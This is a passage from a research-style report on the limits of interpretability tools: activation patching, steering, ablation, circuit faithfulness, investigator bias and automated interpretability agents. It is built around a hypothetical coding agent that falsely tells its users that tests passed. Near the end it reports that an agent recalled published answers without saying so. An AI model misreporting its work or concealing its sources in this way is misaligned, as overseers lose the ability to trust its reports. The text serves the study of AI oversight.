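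Both sides agree that such directions are probably common in MLPs between two communicating components. They disagree about whether a patch that works through one gives a false explanation or reveals real structure in the network. Méloux and colleagues think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. An incident report is wrong about what happened if it describes a normally inactive pathway as the agent's own reasoning, however well the patch controls the model.

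*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. Pushing activations outside their natural range can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a hidden pathway and give a misleading result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that nobody has ground truth for telling these cases apart in a real network.

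### Several explanations that pass every test

Even if an intervention stays within the natural range, more than one explanation may predict its result. Méloux and colleagues' network for the two-switch problem had two hidden layers of three neurons each. For each of the 85 sub-networks that reproduced the network's answers, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as "at least one is on". They found 45,543 interpretations consistent with the activations, an average of about 536 per sub-network.

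They then applied a stricter test based on interventions. They wrote down two algorithms for the problem and assigned the intermediate steps of each to groups of neurons. An assignment passed if patching those neurons always changed the network's answer exactly as changing the corresponding step would change the algorithm's. They found 159 assignments that passed, including some for each algorithm. Many of these place the same algorithm in different neurons. But two that use different algorithms are enough to show the problem, because an engineer who had tested only one of them would have seen every intervention succeed.

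Larger networks had more competing explanations. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of gate interpretations from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to about 3,700. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks. But the reduction levelled off after four functions, and nobody can count the alternatives in a large model.

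Steering has the same weakness. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behaviour, because many changes to a model's activations don't affect its output. In the toy network, for example, adding (0, 0, 4), (0, 2, 0) or (7, 2, 0) to the hidden values (1, 0, 1) gives an output of 5 each time, but only the first addition works through h₃ alone.

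### What steering leaves open

Suppose the engineer strengthens the "deception" feature in 100 runs where the tests failed, and the number of reports claiming that they passed rises from 2 to 70. This shows that strengthening the feature can produce false reports, but strengthening a feature for optimism or hurry might do the same. She still has to find out whether the "deception" feature was active in the original incident.

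Steering a feature too strongly can also seem to confirm a false explanation. If the feature had a strength of 2 during the incident and an investigator had to raise it to 40 to get an effect, she may have activated a pathway that the agent never uses. She should record the highest value the feature reaches in ordinary transcripts and not steer above it.

A lack of effect from steering doesn't refute the explanation either. A common method gets a steering direction by averaging the differences in activations between paired examples with and without a behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that this method works worse when those differences point in different directions, which suggests that no single direction represents the behaviour well. If the coding agent makes false reports in several ways, the average direction may match none of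 them.

### When other components make up for a removal

Unlike steering, removing a component is meant to test whether the behaviour needs it, but the rest of the network can respond to the removal. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original answer.

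In several cases, another attention layer a few layers later contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the loss. Removing a layer that contributed 10 points to the correct answer's score would therefore lower that score by only about 3. An investigator who looked only at the final score could wrongly conclude that the layer hardly mattered. The compensation occurred even though the model had been trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and that some researchers had thought was the cause.

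The name "Hydra effect" suggests that other components step in after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, an October preprint, argue that the compensating components were already working against the removed one. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they identified one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the effect on the judgement. They set these core neurons to a range of values and measured the contribution E of other neurons and directions further on:

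E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal values, −1 when they have the values they take for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. The constant "own" is what the later neuron contributes independently of the core, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. With invented values of own = 1 and γ = −3, the neuron contributes −2 in the normal run, which opposes the model's answer. When the core's signal is removed (λ = 0), it contributes +1, which supports the answer. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like compensation for the lost signal.

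The core could influence 81 later neurons and directions. Of these, 68 depended on it reliably, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two new values with a typical error of 9% of the range. Ahmad and colleagues chose which components to test by the words they promote or suppress, and they studied one task at a single token, so the share of opposing components may be quite different elsewhere. The compensation in a long agent transcript could also have other causes.

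Their analysis also shows that "removing" a neuron can mean very different things. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. A value of 5 doesn't distinguish the two statements, so setting the neuron to 5 removes the signal. Setting it to 0, a common way to remove a neuron, corresponds to λ = −5. That pushes the neuron far past its value for the false statement, so the resulting change in behaviour is weak evidence of what the neuron did at 6. Replacing the value with an average over many prompts can cause the same problem on individual prompts.

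### From use to cause

To show that the coding agent used the "deception" feature in the incident, the engineer needs a matched run in which the tests passed and the agent truthfully said so. If the feature is just as active there, it can't explain the difference between the two messages. If it is less active, she can copy its lower value into the incident run and see whether the later layers respond. She should hold the other components at their original values so that they can't compensate. McGrath and colleagues call the change in output measured this way the direct effect, and the change when all components are free to respond the total effect.

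The investigator also has to rule out the possibility that patching the direction activated a pathway that is normally inactive. The effect should remain when she removes the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and it should be larger than the effect of equally large changes in other directions. Patching the whole layer should push the output the same way. If it doesn't, the direction may have worked through a normally inactive pathway, or the layer may contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely in their own case but say they can't rule it out.

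A causal claim is about the total effect, so the investigator has to let the other components respond and rerun the agent many times from the same point. Suppose the false report appears in 60 of 100 unchanged reruns, in 58 with the feature set to its value from the honest run, and in 57 with the heading "Summary of changes" removed. Neither change alone has much effect. If making both changes reduces the number to 6, and the agent still writes accurate summaries of other work, the feature and the heading were probably alternative routes to the same false report. The explanation "the model lied because its deception feature was active" would then be wrong.

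A large drop after changing the feature alone would be much better evidence for her sentence, but she would still have to check whether the template account also predicts it. It might, for example, if the feature responds to the wording of summaries. She would then need a case where the two accounts predict different results, such as a knowingly false report with no heading or stock phrases.

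## How the choice of prompts and transcripts decides the mechanism found

To test the "deception" feature, the engineer has to choose which texts to use and which token, layer and comparison to examine. Different reasonable choices can lead her to different mechanisms for the same behaviour in the same network.

### One neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have given the neuron a neat label that failed on the other two.

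The researchers used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, those for a random direction, or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random selections. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but a neuron was no more likely to have one than a random direction. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

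This happens because each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together within it. Suppose a neuron's activity is the first of two coordinates. Quora's questions about songs lie near (4, 1) and its questions about recipes near (2, 1), while Wikipedia's sentences with dates lie near (4, 9) and its sentences about rivers near (1, 9). The neuron's top sentences will be about songs in Quora and contain dates in Wikipedia. Its activity is about 4 for both, because it doesn't depend on the second coordinate, which separates songs from dates. A random direction will also seem meaningful, because the sentences farthest along it in each region are similar to one another.

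Some directions in BERT did have a stable meaning. For each neuron and word, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by the neuron's activity and checked whether the word became steadily more or less common from group to group. It did for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection of sentences, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. Fewer than one pair in a million would pass in all four by chance, so the stable directions are real, but they are much rarer than the results from any one collection suggest.

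*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that promote one specific next word and takes its prompts from at least two kinds of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activity in only one kind of text.

### Scores that depend on the test

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a task. To test a circuit, they replace the activity of everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For the task in which GPT-2 has to name the person who receives a gift, the score is

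faithfulness = (preference for the right name with only the circuit intact) / (preference in the full model).

Kevin Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their circuit in 2023. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, got scores from below 0% to above 100% for the same circuit. The score depended on the order of the names in the prompt, whether they replaced whole components or single connections, which values they put in, and at which tokens.

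Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the result. If the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1, averaging the preferences first gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%.

Some of these choices change the question being tested as well as the score. Miller and colleagues give an example in which two tests of the same connection give different results, both correct. The connection is part of a tiny network with a known algorithm, and it carries only the position of each character. Setting it to zero destroys this information, so the connection seems necessary. Replacing its value with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both texts, so the connection seems unnecessary.

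The same thing can happen with the coding agent if the engineer patches in activations from an honest run that also contains the heading "Summary of changes". Because both runs have the heading, she can't detect its contribution. She may find only the deception feature and conclude that the template account is wrong, even though her test could not have supported that account.

Miller and colleagues also found that the score varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that these outliers mostly come from dividing by a small number. If the full model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, the score is 1,100%, although the two differ by only 0.1. This explains the outliers well but the ordinary spread less clearly, since scores for the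 middle half of Miller and colleagues' prompts could span 50 percentage points.

### Whether a circuit carries over to other prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher also compared circuits for making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The book on the table is". In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because the possible templates are endless.

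But different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) grouped inputs into bands by how common they were, drew three samples from each band, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. For verb agreement, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples of the same band, so much of the difference was noise from the extraction. Noise doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of templates well, because overlap was high within each group. Changing a sentence's structure may matter more than changing how common the input is.

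A more direct test is to take a circuit found on one kind of prompt and see whether it works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and counted a failure only when the loss exceeded measurement noise. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one task, the model read a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a given box contained. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In the gift task, 14 of 21 pairs worked in only one direction and 4 in neither, but when the task was to complete a repeated sequence, all nine pairs worked in both directions.

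Rai and colleagues also mixed prompts from two tasks, arithmetic and the boxes, and extracted a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. But each separate circuit did poorly on the other's task. The arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. If the engineer pooled 50 false reports from the coding agent, she could get one circuit with a high score that combined a template mechanism and a deception mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the examples by which connections matter in each, and treating the groups as hypotheses.

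Some mechanisms do generalise. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that worked across several templates, in natural sentences and with 36 new verb pairs. The exceptions were sentences with an adverb before the verb, and the simplest template, whose activations did not transfer well to the others.

An explanation of one incident needs to hold only for that transcript, so it can be correct even if it fails on other transcripts. That failure matters once the engineer claims that the same mechanism produced the agent's other false reports, or that a fix will prevent future ones.

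### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Simplifying a network can hide a mechanism that matters only on unusual inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to match opening and closing brackets. They reduced the vectors that determine attention to as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

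The simplification kept the directions in which the vectors varied most. These captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth was odd or even, but the network needed finer distinctions for unfamiliar cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same effect in a simpler network. That network identified an easy feature perfectly with only the top two directions, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one.

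A simplified network can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues made each token attend only to its highest-scoring predecessor, the simplified network handled deep nesting slightly better than the original. In networks trained on Java code, the simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. All these networks were small, so the size of the gap in a large model is unknown. But a simplified account is most likely to hold on routine tasks, so an engineer who checks it only on those may miss its failures.

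### A feature that predicted failure

An organisation with many transcripts might search for features that separate failed runs from successful ones. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tried this on a small scale, with GPT-2 small rather than an agent. They gave the model 300 single sentences from the gift task, of which it got 61 wrong, and compared the activity of 24,576 SAE features between the failures and the successes.

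With a threshold of 5% and no correction, chance alone would flag about 1,229 of the 24,576 features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni correction, which left 146 features. The strongest was on average 56 times as active in failures as in successes. Its label concerned cryptographic keys and scored 96 out of 100.

Their first explanation was that the concept of encryption interfered with the task. But in 45 of the 300 sentences someone hands over "the keys", and the feature barely activated on the other 255. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 and on only 19 of the 255, so any feature that responded to the word "keys" would also predict failure.

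Three further checks weakened the explanation:

- Removing the feature did not help. The number of correct answers on the 45 sentences went from three to two.
- A classifier on the full activations predicted failure as well as one on the 100 best features, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.927.
- They generated new sentences with other random seeds. Sentences with "the keys" failed at least 75% of the time in all five samples, but this feature ranked first in only one.

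The correction showed that the 146 differences were too large to be chance, but not what they meant. Their meaning depended on the list of eight objects used in the sentences, which happened to include "the keys". Without the 45 sentences containing "the keys", only five features passed, although the test was also weaker with only 19 failures left. The choice of tokens contributed too, because each feature was averaged over the last three tokens, which include "keys" in a sentence ending "gave the keys to".

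Removing one feature at one layer doesn't rule out a cause spread over several features or in an earlier layer. The failures may also just be GPT-2 continuing with a common phrase such as "gave the keys to the", since the scoring counted any first word other than the right name as a failure.

### A quarter of the prompts

Readers of published case studies see only the prompts that the researchers selected. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, combines facts and refuses requests. They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They describe the published cases as successes and as a biased sample. They did find a mechanism for planning the rhyme of a poem's next line, but the relevant features appeared in only about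 half of the poems.

The quarter is the share of graphs that are satisfying, not the share that are correct. If 25 of 100 graphs are satisfying, 23 of those might be right, or only 10. The tests that Lindsey and colleagues ran on the original model distinguish between these possibilities. They chose their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of those tests, which makes the results more convincing, although they did not formally register their hypotheses.

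A reader may therefore infer that the mechanisms probably operate in the published cases, but not that a graph of a new prompt will be informative. Lindsey and colleagues could also drop a prompt when its graph was unclear, whereas an incident investigator has to explain the transcript she has. She can still choose among its tokens, since each graph explains only one. If each token independently had a 25% chance of giving a satisfying graph, trying ten would give her a 94% chance of at least one. The real figure would be lower because graphs for neighbouring tokens have much in common, but if her report shows only the best graph, readers can't tell how many she tried.

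### One transcript and thousands of tokens

The engineer has even more freedom with the coding agent's transcript. Suppose it has 40,000 tokens, and each layer's dictionary has 20 features with labels about deception or concealment, each active on 0.1% of tokens for reasons unrelated to deception. If these activations are independent, the chance of finding at least one in an honest transcript depends on how many tokens and layers she chooses to search.

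| Where she looks | Expected chance activations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The word "pass", one layer | 0.02 | 2% |
| A sentence of 15 tokens, three layers | 0.9 | 59% |
| The whole transcript, one layer | 800 | Practically 100% |

Suppose one of these features is active at "pass" in the chosen layer 60% of the time when the agent is lying and 2% of the time when it is honest. If she fixed the token and layer in advance, finding an active feature there multiplies the odds of a lie by 30 and raises a probability of 50% to 97%. If she would have accepted an activation anywhere in the sentence and in any of three layers, she would find one in about 84% of lies and 59% of honest transcripts, so finding one would raise the probability from 50% to only about 59%. In a transcript full of security code, chance activations would be more common and both results weaker.

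The token and layer are only two of the choices she can fix before looking.

| Choice | How it can decide the result | What she could write down first |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Features at "pass" may have nothing to do with the earlier decision to skip the tests | The word "pass" and the point where the agent stopped working on the bug |
| Layer | The same search can succeed in one layer and fail in the next | One layer, chosen on other transcripts |
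| Contrast case | Patching can't reveal the effect of anything that both runs share | One honest run with the heading and one without it |
| Examples shown | The clearest graphs and top texts hide the unclear ones | A rule, such as ten texts drawn at random from the feature's whole range |

She often won't know enough to fix these choices in advance, but she can run every reasonable combination and report all the results. Five tokens, four layers and three contrast cases make 60 analyses, of which about 3 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. If removing the feature has a significant effect in only 4 of them, that is weak evidence, even if one of the 4 would look impressive by itself. An effect in 54 would be hard to dismiss, although the analyses overlap and so aren't 54 independent confirmations. If the effect appears in all 20 analyses with one contrast case and in none of the other 40,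 she should look at how that case differs from the incident, such as a missing heading.

She can also explore the incident transcript freely, settle on one token, layer and contrast case, and then test the resulting explanation on new runs of the agent. The new runs should differ from the original in wording and kind of bug. Otherwise a feature that responds to some word in the original task could pass the test, as the feature for cryptographic keys would have passed on any sample with enough keys.

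## How far investigators trust what the tools show

Even if the engineer chooses her token, layer and contrast case in advance, she must still decide how far to believe the result. She can trust it too much, favor a reading that confirms what she already believes, or misunderstand what it shows.

Overtrust means believing a tool more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose an investigator's attribution graph traces only a third of the influence on the word "pass" back to the prompt. She overtrusts the graph if she reports its path from a heading in the prompt to "pass" as an established fact. Confirmation bias means accepting evidence more readily when it fits the cause one expects. If she suspects deception, she may stop searching when she finds an active "deception" feature but try another layer when she finds none. Misreading means drawing a conclusion that a correct output doesn't support.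 For example, a graph may correctly show that a "report success" feature made the word "pass" more likely, and she may conclude that the agent chose to hide the missing tests. A more accurate tool would make overtrust less harmful, but she could still misread its output.

### Data scientists who missed errors in the data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each participant received 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two explanation tools. One tool displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age. The other, SHAP, assigned each input a contribution to a more complicated model's prediction.

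The task contained six common problems. Participants noticed 2.5 of them on average, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They noticed the four problems that were defects in the data in only 11 of 44 opportunities. For example, the researchers had changed the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, which made the predictions jump at that age. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

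Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw scrambled explanations that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real explanations, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion or significantly less willing to deploy the model. Over two-thirds of all participants rated the model ready for deployment.

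### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell from an explanation that a model's answer is wrong. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, using image classifiers and four kinds of visual explanation. When participants saw one explained answer at a time, they believed 66–76% of the correct answers and 54–67% of the wrong ones, depending on the explanation method and the images.

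*HIVE* calls this confirmation bias. It seems closer to overtrust, because most participants knew little about the bird species in the pictures and had no theory of their own to confirm.

Seeing an explanation of an error can leave people understanding it less well. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), 150 online workers started from a known error, as an incident investigator does. They saw an image that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct label, and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. They were right 81% of the time without saliency maps and 73% with them. In a stricter second experiment, where nobody took part in both conditions, they were right 73% of the time without maps and 63% with them. The maps did the most harm when the classifier had confused similar-looking objects or had apparently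 relied on the background. The workers saw five maps at once, so one good map might have worked better.

### How much a convincing story is worth

Suppose the engineer gives the deception account a probability of 40% before she uses a tool. Suppose also that the tool produces a convincing story for a hypothesis 90% of the time when the hypothesis is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. All these numbers are invented. If she gets a convincing story, the probability becomes

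0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

The story raises her belief only from 40% to 50%. She would overtrust the tool if she took the 90% as the probability that the story is true.

Confirmation bias makes a convincing story even weaker evidence, because an investigator who tries layers and features until something fits will find such stories for more wrong hypotheses. If she found them for only 10% of wrong hypotheses and still for 90% of correct ones, a convincing story would raise the probability that her hypothesis is correct to 86%. She therefore has more to gain from making false stories rarer than from making true ones more convincing.

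The *HIVE* results suggest that 60% is a plausible figure for wrong hypotheses. Participants believed a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, by a factor of 1.02 to 1.37 depending on the method, compared with 1.5 in the example. At those ratios, a convincing explanation would raise a probability of 40% to between 41% and 48%. The comparison is rough because participants judged whether an answer was right, not what had caused it.

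### Causes that nobody has suggested

An investigator may also never consider the true cause. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in the training data of image classifiers, such as a hospital's tag on the X-rays of one age group. They counted a classifier as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time, so they knew the right explanation.

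In the study's experiment with people, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the classifier's answers. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible false cues. Only one kind of explanation, concept activation, helped people detect that a classifier relied on a false cue, and only when they had been warned and the cue was visible. Concept activation measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user has named.

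The methods could also produce false alarms. In a separate analysis without human participants, saliency maps sometimes seemed to show that a classifier relied on a planted cue when it didn't. Naming a suspected cause can therefore help an investigator find it, but it can also lead her to conclude that the cause is present when it isn't.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown false cues. Both claims could be right, because an explanation can contain information that its readers don't notice. For example, the defects in the census data were visible in the charts, but most participants missed them.

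### Correct explanations that people misread

To study misreading separately from faulty tools, researchers need explanations they know are correct. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) got these from simple, transparent models. Their 200 participants, mostly without technical training, saw four types of explanation for a model that predicted disease. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, choosing between "true", "false" and "cannot infer".

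One chart showed how much each of seven measurements mattered to the model overall, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. So "cannot infer" was the correct answer to the statement that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the risk of diabetes. Participants correctly judged what this chart did show 68% of the time. But when an explanation couldn't settle a statement, they chose "cannot infer" at most 39% of the time for any type of explanation, compared with 33% for guessing. For two of the four types, including this chart, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who chose "cannot infer".

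Participants may have relied on what they already knew about diabetes. The engineer could make the same mistake with an attribution graph. She knows why a person might lie about unfinished work, so she can easily assume a motive that the graph doesn't show.

### Displays of activations and SAE features

All these experiments used older tools, and most studied models that classify images or tables of data. Newer experiments have used the internals of language models. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 members of the public to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Some then saw a diagram, computed from the model's activations, of how empathetic, honest or toxic the chatbot would probably be. After ten minutes of chatting, those who had seen the diagram rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who hadn't.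 They were no more confident than the other group that they could predict its unintended behaviour.

The effect on trust is uncertain. The group that saw the diagram had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment also made ten comparisons at the 5% level, so one positive result by chance would not be surprising. Participants made their predictions before seeing the diagram, so the experiment didn't measure whether it improved them. They rated the diagram's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but that rating is poor evidence that it helped them understand the chatbot.

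In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) tested explanations built from SAE features. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. A judge then had to decide from an example text whether a model had seen toxic comments in training. Adding the most important SAE feature, or the top two, didn't improve the judge's accuracy. Adding three, four and five features improved it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points respectively.

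An ideal reasoner could have extracted almost all the useful information from three features, so the judge left some unused. But the judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, so the small gains don't show how much a human investigator would learn or whether she would trust the features too much. None of these experiments tested professionals who use SAEs, attribution graphs or NLAs. Such users know more about the tools' limits than the public does, but the data scientists in the census experiment were professionals too.

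### When explanations improved decisions

Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. Explanations did help in some cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people had to detect deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI system. Highlighting the words that mattered to the system improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews improved it by 8. In another experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by −2 to 1 percentage points.

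Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how well people could do without help. Participants were poor at detecting deception, so the reviews contained a lot of information they weren't using. For product reviews, the explanations added little to what people could already see. The researchers recommend first measuring how people perform without an explanation, then choosing one that supplies the information they miss.

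But better decisions don't prove that an explanation is true. Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also improved accuracy, by 7 points. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more closely or follow the system's answer more often. If an organisation found that its investigators did better with attribution graphs, it would need a similar control, such as graphs with shuffled labels.

Trust also depends on the tool. In the census survey, GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and had less confidence in the model when the explanations were scrambled. But explanations that are easy to understand can still mislead. In the disease experiment, people drew more unsupported conclusions from the explanations they understood best.

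### Procedures for investigators

One remedy for confirmation bias is to compare rival explanations side by side. In *HIVE*, participants who judged saliency maps for bird pictures one at a time accepted 72% of the classifier's correct answers and 67% of its wrong ones. When participants saw maps for four possible answers together, they picked the right one 71% of the time if the classifier had been right, compared with 25% for guessing. If the classifier had been wrong, they found the right answer only 26% of the time but identified the classifier's actual answer 54% of the time. The last figure is the most relevant to an investigator, who wants to know what the model did. The evidence for side-by-side comparison is encouraging but limited, because the tasks differed in other ways and another explanation method reached only 34% even when the classifier was right.

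The engineer could ask a colleague to prepare the strongest versions of the deception account and the template account, using the same data and equal effort for each. She should also allow the answer "neither", because both accounts could be wrong.

In a blind analysis, the analyst makes a judgement before seeing information that could influence it. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators worked this way when they looked for patterns in BERT's neurons. The engineer's colleague could similarly mix the features from the incident with features from honest runs and give them to her unlabelled. If she finds signs of deception equally often in both, her reading of the incident features isn't evidence of a lie.

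Planted cases test the investigator and the tool together. The organisation could train some copies of the coding agent to make false reports by completing a template and others by concealing failed tests, then have investigators diagnose each copy without knowing how it was trained. If investigators find the deception account convincing for 18 of 20 copies that conceal failures and 12 of 20 that complete a template, those are the 90% and 60% rates from the earlier example. The organisation should also include causes that the investigators haven't been told about, and copies that behave normally, to measure false alarms.

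Telling investigators their scores may also reduce overtrust slightly. Participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 (3 is fair, 4 is good), then lowered the rating to 3.5 after learning their scores. But the study didn't test whether they judged later explanations more carefully.

Xuan and colleagues recommend stating explicitly what an explanation leaves open, so that readers don't misread it, although their experiment didn't test this. The organisation could adapt their questionnaire to check the incident report before publication. A colleague who sees only the tool's output would mark each sentence of the diagnosis as true, false or impossible to infer. If a graph traces the word "pass" to a "report success" feature, the colleague should mark "the feature made 'pass' more likely" as true and "the agent wanted to hide the missing tests" as impossible to infer.

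## Automated agents that diagnose the wrong cause

The engineer could also give the investigation to an interpretability agent, a language model that chooses and runs experiments on another network and reports what it finds. Such an agent can test far more features than she can, but it can still identify the wrong cause, and its reports tend to read well whether or not they are right.

### From hypothesis to report

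Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1. It studies one component of a network at a time, such as an attention head, which moves information between tokens. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments, giving a reason for each. Its tools include activation patching, displays of which tokens a head attends to, and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into predictions for the next word. When the agent has no more experiments to request, it writes a short description of the component and summarizes the main evidence. On average it needed 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

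Such an agent can make errors at every step. Suppose the engineer gives it the false test report. If its hypotheses don't include the template account, it may never run the experiment that would distinguish that account from deception. If it looks up the "deception" feature, it gets a correct number with a label that may be wrong. If false reports fall from 60 to 52 per 100 reruns, it may treat the drop as confirmation, although chance could easily produce that difference. It also decides when to stop, and may do so as soon as one explanation fits.

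The final report may leave out the failed tests and abandoned hypotheses, which stay in the agent's log. If each of 14 independent tests had a 5% chance of a misleading positive result, the chance of at least one would be 51%. A report that cited only that result would seem to confirm the agent's explanation. The engineer should at least ask how many tests the agent ran.

### Six circuits with published answers

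Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a role in the published analysis. By this measure the agent seemed competitive with the experts, although it usually fell short of full agreement. But the agent's underlying language model did about as well when it read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments, so the agent's extra experiments did little for its score. The test was also fairly lenient. Each circuit had only two to seven roles, so a vague description could be matched to the right one.

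One of the circuits was for a task in which GPT-2 names the person who receives a gift. When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit directly, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave each one's role without running any experiments. During the analysis, it had never said that it recognised the task. Most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and some were wrong, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that it was remembering the answer. For the task about objects in boxes, Claude didn't show the same recall but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

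To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed the results for the gift task with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain the agent's accuracy. But it is unclear whether, below that level, the agent recognised real patterns despite the noise or filled them in from memory.

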